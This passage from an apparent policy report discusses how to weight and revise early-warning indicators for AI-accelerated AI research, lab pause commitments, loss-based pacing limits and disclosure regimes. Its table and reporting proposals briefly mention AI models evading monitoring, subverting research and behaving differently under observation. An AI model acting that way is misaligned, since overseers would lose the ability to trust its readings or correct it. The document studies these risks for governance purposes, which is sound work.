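Small changes like these are easy to manipulate. Someone who wants a higher weight for an indicator can count the episode as a full event, choose a start date just after the indicator moved, or use the edition of the data in which it moved most. With two options each, these three decisions give eight versions of the update, and a designer who already knows the results can choose the one they prefer without lying. Companies that would have to slow down after an alarm have an interest in which version is chosen, as do campaigners who want them to slow down.

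The designers should therefore publish a revision rule before the next episode. It would need to fix at least these points:

- what size of acceleration counts as an episode, against which baseline, and how long it has to last;
- who decides how much of it AI caused, and what fraction of an event each level of confidence is worth;
- what reading counts as a hit, and how early it has to come;
- when revisions take effect, and how long the designers keep publishing the old index beside the new one.

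Analysts should also decide how to score alarms that people act on. Suppose an alarm goes off, companies slow down, and no explosion follows. The alarm may have been false, or the response may have worked. Suppose also that the indicator's prior is equivalent to one false alarm in ten years. If the analyst records the new alarm as false, the count becomes two in eleven years, and the estimated false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 18%. With a hit rate of 50%, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 2.75. A few successful responses could therefore convince people that the indicator is useless. It is better to record such cases as unresolved and leave the weight unchanged.

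The response to an alarm also needs to be decided in advance. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, proposes that a company commit to pausing development if it makes three years of software progress (at the 2020–23 pace) in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. For a company that used to halve its training requirements every year, this means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. The pause would last until the company had adopted protective measures, such as security good enough to stop a government from stealing its models.

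The long period reduces the risk that a lucky run of discoveries sets off the trigger. If AI is highly likely to be the cause, luck is a less plausible explanation, and Forethought would accept one year's worth of progress in six months instead. This weights the evidence sensibly without a formal index, because strong evidence about the cause makes up for a shorter record of fast progress. If progress is fast enough but its cause is unclear, Forethought also wants companies to pause while they investigate.

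A gradual measure can miss a sudden jump, so Forethought adds a test of whether AI can do a range of research tasks by itself. The test only has to be easy enough that an AI capable of tripling the pace of software progress would almost certainly pass it; it doesn't have to measure the speed-up. In an index, this test would be a trigger designed to catch nearly every real case while accepting more false alarms. But the expectation that such an AI would pass is still a judgement about systems that don't exist yet.

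Companies can break or loosen commitments of this kind. Forethought also wants companies to limit how fast they advance their AI, but a company could exceed its limit if keeping to it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or could replace the limit with a higher one. Fixed rules would be worse, because early weights will probably be wrong. A delay before any looser rule takes effect would help, because a company then couldn't raise a threshold in the month it expected to cross it.

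### What regular measurements would teach

Revising the weights requires new data, and several people have proposed what companies should disclose. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Kaplan wants companies to track four things together: pretraining loss, overall capability after training, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

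Companies would first have to make their loss figures comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, so comparing losses per token directly could place a company on the wrong side of that threshold. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, if both companies used the same text.

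Measurements can also change meaning once they become limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would pass any limit on how low loss may go. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods without using them. Loss would then stay flat while unused progress built up, and could drop suddenly if the limit were lifted. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do some good. But an index's false-alarm rate from the years before a limit wouldn't apply afterwards, so its designers should reconsider the weight on loss as soon as a limit takes effect.

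Data on compute would help with the dispute over what caused Anthropic's speed-up. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. He argues that almost any limit on AI research depends on such checks, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

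Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with the distribution of compute, the share of research spending that goes to capital, AI's use in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert the research. Industry totals would protect companies' secrets but hide an acceleration at a single company, so an index needs each company's figures even if the public doesn't see them.

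Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could supply those figures. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations to monitor metrics such as the AI-led share, verify safety practices and report incidents. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with them. He also wants legislation to require evaluators and to set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

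| Measurement | What it would teach about the weights |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss on shared text | How often loss falls sharply in ordinary years, and whether other indicators move with it |
| Capability of unreleased models | How many months a trigger on public scores would lose |
| AI's speed-up of research | Whether an acceleration counts as an episode, and as what fraction of one |
| Ability to evade monitoring | How far to trust readings that depend on models behaving normally under observation |
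| Verified compute allocation | How much of an acceleration came from extra chips |

The most valuable of these is probably how much AI speeds up research, measured by trials or by evaluators with access to company records, because the fraction that each future episode adds to a hit rate depends on it. It is also the hardest to measure and the one companies have most reason to keep secret.

Private access would let evaluators revise the weights, but other people would have to take the revisions on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of outsiders "verifying" company claims is premature, because the field has no settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk and companies don't make standardised claims to check. She concludes that developing safety standards requires open evidence. METR has also published a proposal for better informing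 the public about these risks. For the weights, the most useful disclosure would be a dated series for each indicator, released after a delay if necessary. Year-old figures would help competitors less than current ones, and would still show whether an indicator moved before or after an acceleration.
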